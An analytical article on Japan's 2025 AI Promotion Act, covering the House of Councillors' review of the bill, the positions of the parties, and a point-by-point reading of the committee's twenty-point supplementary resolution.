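# Japan's House of Councillors and the 2025 AI Promotion Act: the review and the twenty-point supplementary resolution

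## The bill and the force of a supplementary resolution

The AI Promotion Act (Act No. 53 of 2025, on promoting the research, development and use of AI-related technology) is Japan's first law devoted to artificial intelligence. The House of Councillors was the second chamber of Japan's parliament, the Diet, to consider the bill, and passed it on 28 May 2025. A day earlier, the chamber's Cabinet Committee, the standing committee that examines bills from the Cabinet Office, had approved the bill and adopted a supplementary resolution (*futai ketsugi*) listing twenty points the government should attend to when it carries out the law.

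The resolution has no legal force, but it deserves attention because of the kind of law it accompanies. The Act prohibits nothing and contains no penalties. Under it, the government is to write a plan, draw up guidelines, look into harmful cases and advise firms, and ministers and officials decide nearly everything about how to do this. The Diet votes on neither the plan nor the guidelines, so a committee that wanted a say in them had to state its views while it was still considering the bill.

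### From study group to statute

The bill took nearly two years to prepare. The lawyer 福岡 (2025), in *AI新法を読み解く* ("Reading the new AI law"), dates the start to 11 May 2023, when the government's AI Strategy Council began work. A study group on AI legislation followed in August 2024. It published a draft report on 26 December, took public comments until 23 January 2025 and submitted the final version on 4 February. The Cabinet sent the bill to the Diet on 28 February.

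The Cabinet Office's one-page summary of the bill, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（AI法案）概要*, gave two reasons for legislating. First, Japan was behind in AI investment and use. It ranked twelfth in private AI investment in 2023, with about $0.7 billion against $67.2 billion in the United States, and 9% of individuals used generative AI, compared with 46% in the United States and 56% in China. Second, the public was uneasy. Only 13% of Japanese respondents thought existing rules and laws made AI safe to use, and 77% thought AI needed regulation, a higher share than in the United States, Germany or China.

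The officials who drafted the bill saw public anxiety mainly as an obstacle to AI use, though that last figure could just as well support a stricter law than the one the Cabinet proposed. The Cabinet Office's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（仮称）* (2025) explains the January draft article by article for the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, which vets government bills. It cites a 2024 poll in which about 80% of people who had used AI felt more hope than worry, while about 70% of those who had never used it felt more worry. It concludes that the government had to dispel this worry to spread the technology.

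The drafters also had to explain why Japan needed another framework law when it already had one for science and innovation and one for the digital society. They answered that the science law covers research but not everyday use, the digital law covers the use of information but not research, and neither deals with national security. They modeled the bill on a 2014 law on health and medical strategy, which covers the whole process from laboratory research to practice.

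The lower house considered the bill first. Its Cabinet Committee adopted a fifteen-point supplementary resolution on 24 April; the text is in the House of Representatives' *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案に対する附帯決議* (2025). The upper house took up the bill in plenary session on 16 May, its Cabinet Committee voted on 27 May, and the full chamber passed the bill by majority the next day, as The Japan News' *Japan’s House of Councillors passes AI promotion bill* (2025) reported. The Act was promulgated on 4 June, and most of it took effect at once. The chapters on the AI Basic Plan and the AI Strategic Headquarters needed some preparation, and the Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略専門調査会における検討状況について* (2025) gives 1 September 2025 as the date on which the whole Act was in force.

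### What the Act provides

The Act is short, with 28 articles in four chapters. Its purpose, under Article 1, is for the government to improve citizens' lives and achieve sound economic growth by promoting AI in a comprehensive and planned way (official bilingual text, Japanese Law Translation, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律*, 2025).

Article 2 defines "AI-related technology" as technology that artificially substitutes for the human intellectual abilities of cognition, inference and judgement, together with technology for the information systems that use it to turn an input into an output. In their January explanation, the drafters gave machine learning and natural language processing as examples, along with chips that speed up training, methods for cleaning data, and digital watermarks. They mainly had general-purpose AI in mind, so unlike Japanese road law on self-driving equipment, they did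 not tie the definition to one task. The definition has no threshold of size, capability or risk, so nothing in the Act singles out the most powerful systems for heavier duties.

Article 3 sets out the principles. Japan is to keep the ability to develop AI at home and make its AI industry more competitive, partly for security reasons (paragraph 2). The government is to promote research and use together (paragraph 3), and Japan is to endeavour to lead in international cooperation (paragraph 5). AI research or use with wrongful aims or by improper methods could encourage crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement, so transparency and other safeguards are obligatory (paragraph 4). In one of the drafters' examples, a developer trains a model on virus-writing data so that people without expertise can produce malware. In another, a developer knowingly trains on a pirate site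 and does nothing to stop the model from producing near-copies. The other examples are a fraudster who synthesises someone's voice and an employee who types customer data into a tool without knowing who will receive it.

Articles 4 to 8 assign responsibilities to the national government, local governments, research institutions, businesses and citizens. One Asia Lawyers' *日本の AI 法制* (2026), a newsletter on the Act for companies, describes Article 7 as in substance the only provision addressed to firms. Article 7 applies to anyone who intends to develop or provide products or services that use AI, or to otherwise use AI in a business. Both a company that builds a model and a bank that buys it to screen loan applications are therefore "AI business operators".

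Article 7 gives operators two duties. They are to endeavour to use AI actively to make their business more efficient and create new industries, and they must cooperate with national and local government measures. Research institutions (Article 6) and citizens (Article 8) need only *endeavour* to cooperate, a difference the drafters intended. The drafters used the strict Japanese form for "must" only three times in the Act: for the safeguards in Article 3, for respect for the independence of university researchers in Article 6, and for the cooperation of firms. They justified firms' duty to cooperate by the role of businesses in carrying research into society. Yet the Act attaches no consequence to a refusal, and the scope of the duty depends on which measures the government later adopts.

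Much of that content comes through Article 13, under which the government is to draw up Guidelines for proper research, development and use, in keeping with the spirit of international norms. The drafters mainly had in mind the principles and code of conduct of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 countries began in 2023 under Japan's chairmanship. They said explicitly that the Guidelines would not be compulsory, and saw no problem with this because the international norms do not oblige governments to compel anyone either. The law firm One Asia Lawyers nonetheless warns companies not to conclude that they need do nothing. In its view, the Guidelines and an older set of guidelines for AI businesses together serve as the practical code of conduct on matters the statute does not address.

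The remaining basic measures concern research (Article 11), shared computing facilities and data (Article 12), skilled people (Article 14), education (Article 15) and international cooperation (Article 17). Article 18 brings these measures together in the AI Basic Plan. The AI Strategic Headquarters drafts the plan, and the prime minister asks the Cabinet to adopt it and then publishes it without delay. Articles 19 to 24 set up the headquarters. The prime minister chairs it, the chief cabinet secretary and a minister for AI strategy serve as deputies, and every other minister is a member. The same ministers make up the Cabinet, so they approve the plan they drafted.

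Finally, the review clause, Article 2 of the Supplementary Provisions, requires the government to review how the Act is working in light of international trends and other changes, and to take measures if it finds them necessary. The clause sets no deadline and doesn't mention risk or new legislation. The drafters went further in their explanation, saying that the government would consider its response, including legislation, if risks that had not yet surfaced emerged or looked likely to. The committee returned to this idea in its resolution.

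### What the government can do to a firm

Article 16 is the closest the Act comes to enforcement. It directs the government to gather information on AI trends in Japan and abroad, analyse cases in which wrongful or improper development or use of AI has infringed people's rights and interests, and consider countermeasures. Based on the results, the government gives operators and others "guidance, advice" or information, or takes "other necessary measures".

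Under the Act, officials can study a case, contact the company, tell it what they think it should change, and warn the public. They cannot fine the company, order it to alter or withdraw a product, search its offices or demand its documents, and the Act creates no licence that they could revoke. Article 25 lets the headquarters request materials and explanations from ministries, local governments and other public bodies. It may only ask others, including private firms, for cooperation, and only where it finds a particular need. The drafters intended this second power as a fallback, for things like hearings with outside experts.

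Companies that use AI are still subject to other laws, including those against fraud and copyright infringement. The Cabinet Office presented the bill as an addition to the criminal code and the laws for particular industries.

The enacted text has no provision for publishing the names of offending firms, so the government's power to do so is less clear than some early coverage suggested. Jiji Press' *悪質事業者名を公表 AI法案、罰則見送り* (2025) reported on 20 January 2025, citing government officials, that the bill would let the state investigate malicious cases and name the businesses involved, but would not include penalties or improvement orders. The drafters' note on Article 16, also from January 2025, mentions a review of existing systems and alerts to the public about cases that might infringe rights, but not naming firms. The Cabinet Office's English summary, *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research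 and Development*, uses "announcement" where the Japanese summary has "provision of information", and neither version mentions the names of firms.

The Act therefore leaves open whether officials may publicly name a firm or service. They could treat naming as a way of providing information, or as one of the "other necessary measures", and an alert about a dangerous service would be of little use without the service's name. A firm could reply that publicity meant as a punishment needs clearer authority than a catch-all phrase.

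### How a committee attaches a resolution

The National Diet Library's research guide *Treaties, Resolutions, Petitions, and Statements of Questions / Written Answers* defines supplementary resolutions as resolutions that committees make when they vote on a bill or other item before them. The parties prepare the draft beforehand, and the committee votes on it separately from the bill. By custom, the responsible minister then replies that the government will respect the resolution's purpose. The House of Councillors' *2024年12月23日 参議院地方創生及びデジタル社会の形成等に関する特別委員会 会議録抄* (2024) records a typical case. Immediately after a special committee approved a bill on digital administration, committee member Makiko Kishi moved a draft on behalf of five parliamentary groups, including the ruling Liberal Democrats and the opposition Constitutional Democrats, and read it aloud.

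The resolution opens with a nearly fixed formula, which says that in enforcing the law the government "should take appropriate measures" on the points that follow. The House of Councillors' Cabinet Committee used it in the *Supplementary Resolution to the Act on Promotion of Ensuring Security* (2022), on economic security, and again in the *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案に対する附帯決議* (2025), on AI. The lower house committee used slightly softer wording, calling on the government to bear its points in mind and leave nothing undone in applying the law.

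The supplementary resolution uses "should" because, under the constitution, it cannot use "must". A bill becomes law when both houses pass the same text. A supplementary resolution is the opinion of one committee in one house and is not part of that text. It gives officials no new powers and citizens no new rights, and no court can enforce it. A later government can disregard it without repealing anything.

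If the upper house had amended Article 16 to include a power to name firms, the government would have held that power from the day the Act took effect. But the lower house would have had to vote again on the amended bill, and the change would have needed a majority in both chambers. By passing a resolution instead, the committee could put twenty requests on record and still see the bill become law the following day, but every request depended on the government's willingness to act.

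Political pressure can affect that willingness. The minister's promise is recorded in the minutes, and when ruling and opposition parties have proposed a resolution together, the government cannot easily dismiss it as an opposition complaint. Any member of the Diet can also later submit a written question asking what the government has done about a single point of the resolution. The Cabinet must answer within seven days of receiving the question, according to the National Diet Library's guide, but the answer does not have to be satisfactory.

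The reach of such pressure is easiest to see in a case with a long record, such as the special law to let the emperor abdicate, which the Diet was considering in June 2017. The Cabinet Secretariat's *天皇の退位等に関する皇室典範特例法案に対する附帯決議* (2017) records the resolution attached to the bill. It called on the government to study how to secure the imperial succession, including the possibility of new family branches headed by women, and to report promptly to the Diet, and it said the matter could not be put off. On 30 June 2026, nine years later, the government submitted a bill to revise the Imperial House Law. Jiji Press' *Diet Leaders Urge Further Discussions on Stable Imperial Succession* (2026) reported the next day that the leaders of both chambers had already drafted a supplementary resolution for that bill too, calling for discussion of a stable succession to continue.

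## The parties' cases for and against the bill

The Japan News reported that five parties supported the bill in the upper house vote of 28 May 2025. They were the ruling Liberal Democrats and Komeito, and the opposition Constitutional Democratic Party, Japan Innovation Party (Nippon Ishin no Kai) and Democratic Party for the People. The Japanese Communist Party and Reiwa Shinsengumi, a small left-wing party, voted against it.

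The opposition had more leverage in the lower house, where the coalition had lost its majority in October 2024 and needed outside votes to pass any important bill. The coalition kept its majority in the upper house until the July 2025 election, so it could have passed the bill there alone when the plenary session took it up on 16 May.

### The government's case

The Cabinet Office argued that Japan lagged in AI and that its public was uneasy about the technology. The investment figures in its summary of the bill come from Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024* and cover 2023. China was second to the United States with $7.8 billion, and Britain was third with $3.8 billion. Japan's total was $0.7 billion, less than a fifth of Britain's, although Japan has the larger economy.

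The figures on use come from a survey in the communications ministry's 2024 white paper. About 47% of Japanese companies used generative AI in their work, compared with 73% in Germany, 84% in China and 85% in the United States. The gap between Japan and Germany was wider among individuals. In Germany 35% of them used it, nearly four times the share in Japan. This fits the drafters' view that public worry was holding back the spread of AI, though the survey cannot show that worry was the cause.

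For public opinion the Cabinet Office used a 2023 study by the accounting firm KPMG:

| Country | Think current rules make AI safe to use | Think AI needs regulation |
|---|---|---|
| China | 74% | 56% |
| Germany | 39% | 65% |
| United States | 30% | 67% |
| Japan | 13% | 77% |

In these four countries, lower trust in the existing rules went with more support for regulation. The government could fairly conclude that Japan needed a visible legal framework. The poll did not cover the question the Diet had to decide, which was whether guidelines and advice would be enough to reassure people.

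The Cabinet Office defended the lack of penalties by pointing to existing criminal and industry law. In its view, someone who commits fraud with a cloned voice is already breaking the law, and the Act is meant to help officials notice new kinds of harm and respond to them. The summary does not include the common argument that fines and bans would drive developers away.

The government also wanted Japan to become "the friendliest country to develop and utilize AI" while reducing risks in line with international norms, according to the law's English outline, Japanese Law Translation's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization* (2025). This aim is hard to reconcile with heavy regulation, and it suggests that penalties would make Japan less friendly to developers. The investment ranking does little to support that inference, however, because light regulation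 had not been enough to attract investment in 2023, when Japan had no AI law and still came twelfth.

Companies were among those with a say in preparing this policy. The minutes of the advisers' half-hour joint meeting on 4 February 2025, 内閣府's *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025), list the president of the internet company Sakura Internet, a Fujitsu research manager and an NEC specialist representing the business federation Keidanren. Academics, lawyers and an official of an association of consumer advisers also attended.

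### Why the Constitutional Democrats voted yes

The Constitutional Democrats, the largest opposition party, explained their vote in their annual report on their work in the Diet, *国会レポート2025* (立憲民主党, 2025). They agreed with the government that many people were anxious about AI and that Japan was behind in developing and using it. But they objected that the bill set up a system for promoting AI and did too little about its risks.

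They pointed out, for example, that the bill did not state the principle that AI development and use should be human-centred, and did not mention measures against deepfake pornography, including sexual images of children. The party says it attached a supplementary resolution on these and other points and then voted for the bill.

The party does not name the absence of penalties as a shortcoming. Both of its examples are omissions from the text, which a resolution can at least add to the government's list of tasks. The lower house committee's April resolution had already included both, so the party had obtained its main written requests before the upper house began work.

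On other bills that spring, the party got more than a resolution from the government. By its own count, it moved 24 amendments to government bills in the two chambers during the session, and ten passed. Its changes to a bill on active cyber defence added a statement that the government must not unduly restrict the secrecy of communications and gave the Diet a larger role. On a bill to protect whistleblowers, it had the review of the new rules brought forward from five years to three.

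The whistleblower amendment is a useful comparison because the AI bill's review clause had no deadline. Adding one would have been a modest change that left the rest of the bill as it was. The party's account of the AI bill describes the resolution but no amendment.

Amending the bill had become harder by the time the upper house debated it, because any change would have sent it back to the lower house for another vote. The session was due to end on 22 June, 25 days after the final vote, and an upper house election followed in July. One of the Constitutional Democrats' own bills, on places for schoolchildren to go in the early morning, lapsed because it was still before the upper house when the session ended. The timetable only partly explains why the AI bill was not amended, since more than three weeks was enough time to pass a short amendment if the coalition had agreed to it.

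The party's conduct on other bills suggests that it saw this one as incomplete rather than harmful. It also combined a resolution with a yes vote on bills about the My Number identification system, child welfare and the radio spectrum. But it voted against the government's bill on the Science Council of Japan, the national academy, after its amendment failed, because it thought the bill would damage the academy's independence. Under the AI bill, the government would write a plan and run a headquarters. The party accepted the need for both, and voting no would have meant rejecting them because of what the bill left out.

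The Japan Innovation Party and the Democratic Party for the People also voted for the bill in the upper house. We cannot tell from their votes whether they shared the Constitutional Democrats' worries, wanted an even lighter law, or were content with the bill as it stood.

### The Communists and military AI

The Communists thought the bill was dangerous because of what it would help build. Japan Press Weekly's *JCP Shiokawa calls for banning military use of AI* (2025) describes how they first made this argument in the lower house in April. The English-language news service presents the Communist side of events, so its reports are best read as the party's own account of these exchanges. It dates the lower house committee's vote to 18 April, six days before the date on the official text of the committee's resolution, and lists the Communists and Reiwa as the parties opposed.

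Shiokawa Tetsuya, a Communist member of the lower house, connected the description of AI in the bill's basic principles as important from a security perspective to a weapons programme. In December 2023 Japan and the United States had agreed on joint research into AI for unmanned aircraft that would fly with next-generation fighter jets, and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, a large defence contractor, had presented a concept for unmanned aircraft able to carry offensive weapons. Kegoya Masanori, the Defence Ministry's deputy director general for cyber security and information technology, replied that the ministry had not yet decided what the aircraft would be able to do.

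Shiokawa then turned to an American drone with an AI pilot, which the US Air Force had designated a "fighter" in March. He said the AI carried out tasks such as choosing targets under only rough human instructions. He found it unacceptable for Japan to help develop such technology when Article 9 of its constitution renounces war. Kiuchi Minoru, the minister for science and technology policy, answered that the government had no intention of developing fully autonomous lethal weapons. Shiokawa objected that the distinction between fully and partly autonomous weapons was irrelevant and asked the government to rule out military use altogether.

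The two sides remained far apart after that exchange. Kiuchi's assurance covers weapons that find and attack people with no human involved, but not those in which software finds the targets and a soldier approves them, or armed drones that follow a crewed jet and act on general orders. Kiuchi was also describing the current government's intentions, which a later government could change without asking the Diet.

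Inoue Satoshi spoke on the bill in the upper house Cabinet Committee on 27 May, the day the committee approved it. Japan Press Weekly's *JCP Inoue calls for ban on military use of AI* (2025) reports that he opposed the bill as it stood and demanded that it include a ban on military use.

Most of Inoue's evidence came from the armed forces. In a February speech, Morishita Yasunori, chief of staff of the Ground Self-Defense Force (Japan's army), had said that AI and unmanned technology would probably change warfare dramatically. The government had also, for the first time, set aside money for the force to acquire attack drones. Inoue took this as a sign that a plan to put AI and unmanned technology to military use might already be under way.

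Inoue then turned to the purpose of these changes. Morishita had said in the same speech that the force would strengthen itself to become more lethal. After meeting Japan's defence minister in March, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had said he looked forward to working with Japan to improve war-fighting capabilities, lethality and readiness. Inoue asked whether the Defence Ministry would let the Ground Self-Defense Force become more lethal in line with Hegseth's remarks.

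Kegoya, who had also answered Shiokawa, replied that greater lethality "would be one factor involved in terms of reducing our human casualties". Inoue responded that the bill would open the way to AI weapons that could detect and identify targets, then kill or wound people.

In his reply, Kegoya did not dispute the premise. He defended lethality as a way to protect Japan's own personnel, which is a serious argument for a country whose forces might have to fight a larger enemy. But as reported, he did not address the question behind Inoue's demand, which was how far Japan would leave the decision to kill to a machine.

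Inoue gave good evidence of the army's direction but weaker evidence of the part the bill would play in it. An attack drone need not use AI to choose its targets, and Hegseth's remark was about military strength in general. The Defence Ministry also did not need the bill to use AI. Its budget review papers show that it began paying outside advisers on AI in fiscal 2020 and adopted a basic policy on AI use in July 2024. For 2025 it budgeted about ¥118 million for advice and staff training. The ministry acknowledges in the same papers that AI makes errors and can pick up bias from its training data.

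The bill wrote security into the basic principles of a general law on AI. The drafters did this deliberately, to fill a gap in the older framework laws, so the Communists' military reading of the phrase had some basis. But the Japanese word for security also covers economic security, such as keeping a domestic supply of important technology. The text neither orders nor prevents the development of weapons.

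Inoue, at least in the published account, does not address the drawbacks of a complete ban. The ministry has AI projects in seven fields, across its internal bureaus, the staffs of the armed services and the equipment agency. A ban on all military use would have stopped all of them, including any that had nothing to do with weapons. A ban limited to AI that selects human targets would have met Inoue's most serious concern with much less disruption. It would also have forced the government to state its position on partly autonomous weapons.

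The Constitutional Democrats could accept a resolution because they wanted the government to attend to certain matters while carrying out the law. Inoue wanted to take a choice away from the government. A committee resolution cannot do that, so either ban would have had to be in the bill itself.

### Reiwa Shinsengumi and creators' rights

Reiwa joined the Communists in voting against the bill, but its earlier statements on AI concern the livelihoods of performers and artists. Its policy council made these statements on 22 October 2024, in written answers to the Japan Actors' Union. That was four months before the Cabinet sent the bill to the Diet, so the answers show what the party wanted from AI regulation at the time but do not explain its vote.

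The union had asked about AI-generated voices, images and video made without the permission of rights holders. Reiwa answered that using such material was neither quotation nor fair use. It then criticized Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act, which lets developers collect and use works for AI training without permission unless this unreasonably harms the copyright owner's interests.

Its argument was that the law wrongly separates training from generation. Developers usually collect data with a commercial product in mind, so the law should regulate both as a single activity. If the Diet adopted this view, a company could no longer defend its training separately from the product it meant to sell. The answer does not cover whether every developer would then need a licence, or what would happen to research with no commercial aim.

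Reiwa supported its case with an arts workers' association's survey of 26,891 creators, in which 58.5% feared that they would have less work and 93.8% were anxious about harms from AI such as infringement of their rights. These figures do not measure how much work creators had lost. Reiwa added that new technology could threaten existing jobs in every field, and called for rules that would allow its use while protecting existing rights holders.

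The AI bill offered little to a party with these aims. It mentioned copyright infringement as one of the dangers that made transparency necessary, but left Article 30-4 unchanged, so a developer that could lawfully train on an actor's recorded performances before the Act could still do so afterwards.

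## The twenty points and what the upper house added

The upper house committee started from the fifteen points its lower house counterpart had adopted about a month earlier and kept all of them in some form. Nine of its twenty points repeat the earlier wording exactly. The committee split two of the lower house points in two, making seventeen, and added three new ones, on jobs, data centres and technology that reduces AI's risks. The Cabinet Office lists both resolutions among its official materials on the Act.

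The table compares the upper house text with the lower house text.

| Upper house point | Subject | Lower house point | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human dignity, alignment research | 1 | None |
| 2 | Benefits as well as risks | 2 | None |
| 3 | Public information, AI literacy | 3 | None |
| 4 | Jobs and inequality | None | New |
| 5 | Deepfake pornography | 4 | Adds help for victims, education |
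| 6 | Japanese-language AI services | 5 (first half) | Split |
| 7 | Open markets | 6 | None |
| 8 | AI as a strategic field | 5 (second half) | Split; adds overseas expansion |
| 9 | Data centres | None | New |
| 10 | Talent and investment | 7 | None |
| 11 | AI use in government and business | 8 | Adds warning on staff cuts |
| 12 | Risk-reducing technology | None | New |
| 13 | Limits on burdens for firms | 9 (first half) | Split |
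| 14 | Incidents, firms that ignore guidance | 9 (second half) | Split; adds early detection and foreign firms, drops "serious risk" |
| 15 | Hiroshima reporting framework | 10 | None |
| 16 | Constant review | 11 | None |
| 17 | Organisation of the headquarters | 12 | Small rewording |
| 18 | Expert panel | 13 | None |
| 19 | Risk-based regulation | 14 | None |
| 20 | Intellectual property, publicity rights | 15 | Adds regard for rights holders |

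### Requests to act and requests to study

In most of the twenty points, the committee asked the government to act, for example by supporting research, setting up a panel or informing the public. In parts of points 5, 9, 14, 19 and 20, it asked the government to study a matter first and then take any measures that proved necessary.

This affects what counts as compliance. The government complies with point 18 only if it sets up an expert panel. Under point 20, it is to study how to respond to infringements of intellectual property, with new legislation as one option. If officials study the question and conclude that the present law is adequate, they have still done what the committee asked.

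The committee generally asked for industry support outright, but for new compulsory measures only after further study. It called for study first on stronger measures against deepfake pornography, the siting of data centres, firms that ignore official advice, regulation of new risks, and the rights of creators and performers. An effective answer to each of these might require the state to compel someone. The points on supporting industry (6, 7, 8 and 10) don't call for study first, although point 7 includes the words "as necessary".

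### Principles, promotion and literacy

Point 1 makes respect for human dignity a precondition for all AI research and use, in line with the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, which the government adopted in 2019. The Constitutional Democrats had complained that the bill contained no human-centred principle, and the resolution added one. Article 18 of the Act requires the AI Basic Plan to follow the principles in the statute (Japanese Law Translation, *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology*, 2025), but the plan does not have to follow the resolution, which is non-binding.

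Point 1 also asks the government to promote research from the standpoint of AI alignment, which the committee described as making AI operate in line with human ethics, values and purposes. The committee did not say whose values should count when people disagree. It asked only for research, so developers would not have to show that a system was aligned before releasing it.

Under Point 2, the government is to give full weight to the benefits of adopting AI, as well as to minimising risk, in the plan, the Guidelines and the rest of AI policy. If an official proposes a cautious guideline, colleagues are likely to cite this point in response.

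Four points deal with industry. According to point 6, most generative AI services used in Japan are foreign, and their output in Japanese has problems. The public and private sectors are therefore to work on research and data for domestic services built on Japanese large language models. In December 2024, a House of Councillors special committee also favoured domestic suppliers of cloud computing in a resolution attached to a digital administration bill, but its reasons were data sovereignty and economic security. Poor Japanese output is a less durable reason, because it carries less weight as foreign models improve.

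In the same point, the lower house committee also called AI a strategically important field for the nation and asked for support for basic technology and models. The upper house committee made this a separate point 8, gave international competitiveness as the aim, and added support for overseas expansion. Under point 7, the government is to remove barriers to new entrants, including start-ups, and keep the market fair and open. Point 10 covers interdisciplinary training and sufficient public and private investment, with money from the budget. Article 10 of the Act already requires the government to take the necessary financial measures, and neither committee named an amount.

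Article 15 of the Act is about deepening citizens' "understanding and interest" in AI. In point 3, on literacy, both committees also wanted businesses and the public to learn what to watch out for and how to avoid risks, including through schools and adult education.

### Jobs and staff cuts

In point 4, the upper house committee addressed employment, which the lower house resolution did not mention. The committee noted fears that AI would replace jobs and widen economic gaps. The government is to analyse how the spread of AI affects employment and the structure of industry, then support private firms in creating new industries and promote recurrent education (returning to study during working life).

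Point 4 is stronger than the points with the study formula because it calls for analysis first but does not make action depend on the result. The two measures it names suit people who can retrain and move to a growing industry, and neither deals directly with the economic gaps that worried the committee. The committee left room for other measures but named none for people who cannot make that move.

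Point 11 is mostly about encouraging AI use. The lower house committee had asked for conditions in which national and local government and local private businesses could use AI actively. The upper house committee extended this to private businesses in general. Both committees wanted the government to protect personal information and other rights, but the upper house committee asked it to ensure proper use, not just to pay full attention to ensuring it.

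The main addition to point 11 is its last clause, under which the government is to take full care that greater efficiency does not lead to *an'i na* staff cuts. *An'i* means easy, in the sense of taking the easy way out, so the committee was warning against hasty cuts, not all cuts. The clause follows a passage on public bodies and private firms and seems to cover both. The government can decide how many people its own offices employ, but the Act lets it give private companies only guidance and advice, and under Article 7 those companies are to use AI to become more efficient.

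### Deepfake pornography

Both committees asked for strict enforcement of existing laws, protection of victims and stronger requests to site administrators to delete illegal material, with particular attention to images of children. In point 5, the upper house committee added requests for education to prevent harm and a lighter burden on victims who file criminal complaints. Filing a complaint can involve showing the images to the police and describing them, perhaps more than once. The committee did not explain how the government should reduce this burden.

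Deletion still depends on requests, and the committee set no time limit for it. A site that refuses faces no new consequences unless the study of more effective methods, which both committees also wanted, leads to stronger measures.

Point 5 was close to the government's own position. On the day of the committee vote, Takeya Toshiko of Komeito asked whether the bill contained measures to prevent AI-generated child pornography and the sharing of intimate images. *性的ディープフェイクへAI法でどう対応するか*, on the website Kokkai Marugoto Navi, quotes the reply from the minutes. Kiuchi, the minister, said the government expected to investigate under Article 16 and give guidance, advice and information when existing law had difficulty dealing with a case and people's rights were at risk. Point 5 asks for more thorough work within that approach and does not say when a new law would be needed.

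English-language coverage focused on this part of the resolutions. The Japan Times linked the resolutions to a rise in crimes involving AI-made pornography. *Japan's AI Promotion Act* (Dogan Kosterit, 2025) described them as a call for stronger measures against deepfakes and other harmful uses. That description summarizes point 5 fairly but barely covers points 14 and 19, which matter more for the future regulation of companies.

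### Data centres and safer technology

Under Point 9, one of the three new points, the government is to promote data centres strategically, taking electricity supply into account, and to reduce their environmental impact. The committee also wanted the companies that build the centres to give residents and local governments enough information about loss of sunlight and waste heat, two complaints that neighbours might have. The government is then to study how to site data centres so that they coexist with the surrounding area.

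The worry proved well founded. In *AI向けデータセンターに関わる規制緩和に関する意見書*, an opinion for a government panel on deregulation, Sato Ichiro (2026) of the National Institute of Informatics reported that residents in several areas were opposing data centres. Sato attributed this partly to unequal access to information and poor explanation by some operators. Companies were also applying to build the centres as "offices", despite the amount of equipment and the high-voltage power supply, and this may have added to the distrust. Sato also wanted operators to explain the risk of accidents and fires, which point 9 does not mention.

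Under point 12, the government is to promote the development and use of technology that lowers risks such as discrimination, prejudice and the spread of false information. None of these risks is mentioned in the lower house resolution or named among the dangers in Article 3 of the Act. The government is also to work with AI business operators on safety by sharing good practice, but it is again only to encourage them to be transparent and prevent inappropriate output. Point 12 gives examples of what AI systems should not produce, whereas point 1 concerns how they ought to behave in general.

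### How officials should treat firms

The most important changes of wording are in points 13 and 14, which both come from the lower house's ninth point. In the first sentence of that point, the lower house committee told officials who investigate or advise firms to respect trade secrets and avoid excessive burdens or demands for disclosure. In the second, which began with "on the other hand", it told the government to study effective measures for firms that ignore guidance on matters likely to create serious risks, and then to act.

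Together, the two sentences gave officials a rough rule to be gentle in ordinary cases and to prepare something stronger for a firm that refuses to listen when the danger is serious. The upper house committee split them into separate points. It kept the protection of firms almost unchanged as point 13, and in point 14 it dropped both "on the other hand" and the limit to serious risk.

Read literally, point 14 covers even a firm that ignores advice on a minor matter. But the point opens with cases in which someone's rights have been infringed, so its request about uncooperative firms may apply only to those cases. Even then, the test would differ from the lower house's, which depended on how serious a possible danger was and did not require that anyone had been harmed.

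Point 14 also covers foreign firms, which the lower house committee had not mentioned in this context. The addition makes sense because, according to point 6, most generative AI services in Japan come from abroad. A company with no office in Japan may have little reason to answer a letter from the Cabinet Office. The upper house committee first suggested closer international cooperation, and then a study of effective measures.

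Under the rest of point 14, officials are to gather information quickly from both operators and users, share it with those concerned even when nothing has gone wrong, and build a system that detects accidents, or the possibility of them, early.

This is hard to reconcile with point 13. To anticipate an accident, officials might need to know how a model failed in testing or what data went into it, and a company could call either a trade secret. The committee did not define an excessive burden or say which point should prevail. Under the lower house version, officials could at least take the seriousness of the risk as a suggestion of when to press a firm harder. Reports from users ease the problem somewhat, since officials can get them without asking the company, but users see only what a system does in service.

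Point 15 is also meant to reduce firms' reporting work. Under the Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework, AI developers voluntarily report how they follow the G7's international code of conduct. The government is to use these reports as much as possible for reporting duties under existing Japanese law, so that firms do not have to report the same information twice. The Act itself imposes no regular reporting duty on firms, so any reduction would come under other laws.

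### Review, possible regulation and government organisation

Point 16 calls for constant review of the Act, related rules, the AI Basic Plan and the Guidelines, whereas the Act's own review clause covers only the Act. The purpose is to ensure that AI benefits the public and that the government can respond to new risks in time.

Point 19 contains the resolution's only explicit mention of a risk-based approach, which the committee explained as varying the degree of regulation with the degree of risk. Under this point, the government is to study responses that include regulation, but only if a new risk has surfaced that is difficult to deal with under existing laws and guidelines.

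The third condition is stricter than the drafters' January explanation, which also covered risks that looked likely to emerge. Applied literally, point 19 has the government wait for a danger to appear before it studies regulation, which works poorly for harms that are severe the first time they happen. The government can still act sooner, because the same point begins with a request to keep up with the latest knowledge and constantly study the response needed. Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI法見直しの骨子案* (2026) reported that in November 2026 a Cabinet Office working group proposed duties for providers of high-performance AI, including foreign providers, and penalties for defying orders.

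Points 17 and 18 deal with the people who run the policy. The lower house committee wanted to remove the divisions between ministries "as far as possible" so that the AI Strategic Headquarters could direct policy as a whole. The upper house committee asked only to remove the harm those divisions cause, a more realistic aim for a headquarters made up of the ministers themselves. Both committees also wanted the headquarters' secretariat to recruit AI specialists from the private sector, but neither mentioned conflicts of interest, an obvious concern when staff come from companies that the policy affects.

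Under point 18, the government is to set up a varied panel of experts soon, including people who know AI's ethical, legal and social problems. The panel first met on 19 September 2025, according to the Cabinet Office.

### Creators and performers

Both committees asked the government to study how to respond when AI use infringes intellectual property, publicity rights (a person's control over the commercial use of their name or likeness) or similar rights. They asked it to look at what other countries are doing and consider new legislation if necessary. In point 20, the upper house committee added a sentence telling the government to give full consideration to properly protecting rights holders.

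The lower house had left the direction of the study open, and the upper house's new sentence favours protecting people such as illustrators and voice actors. A ministry could still recommend leaving the law unchanged, but it would have to explain how that protects them.

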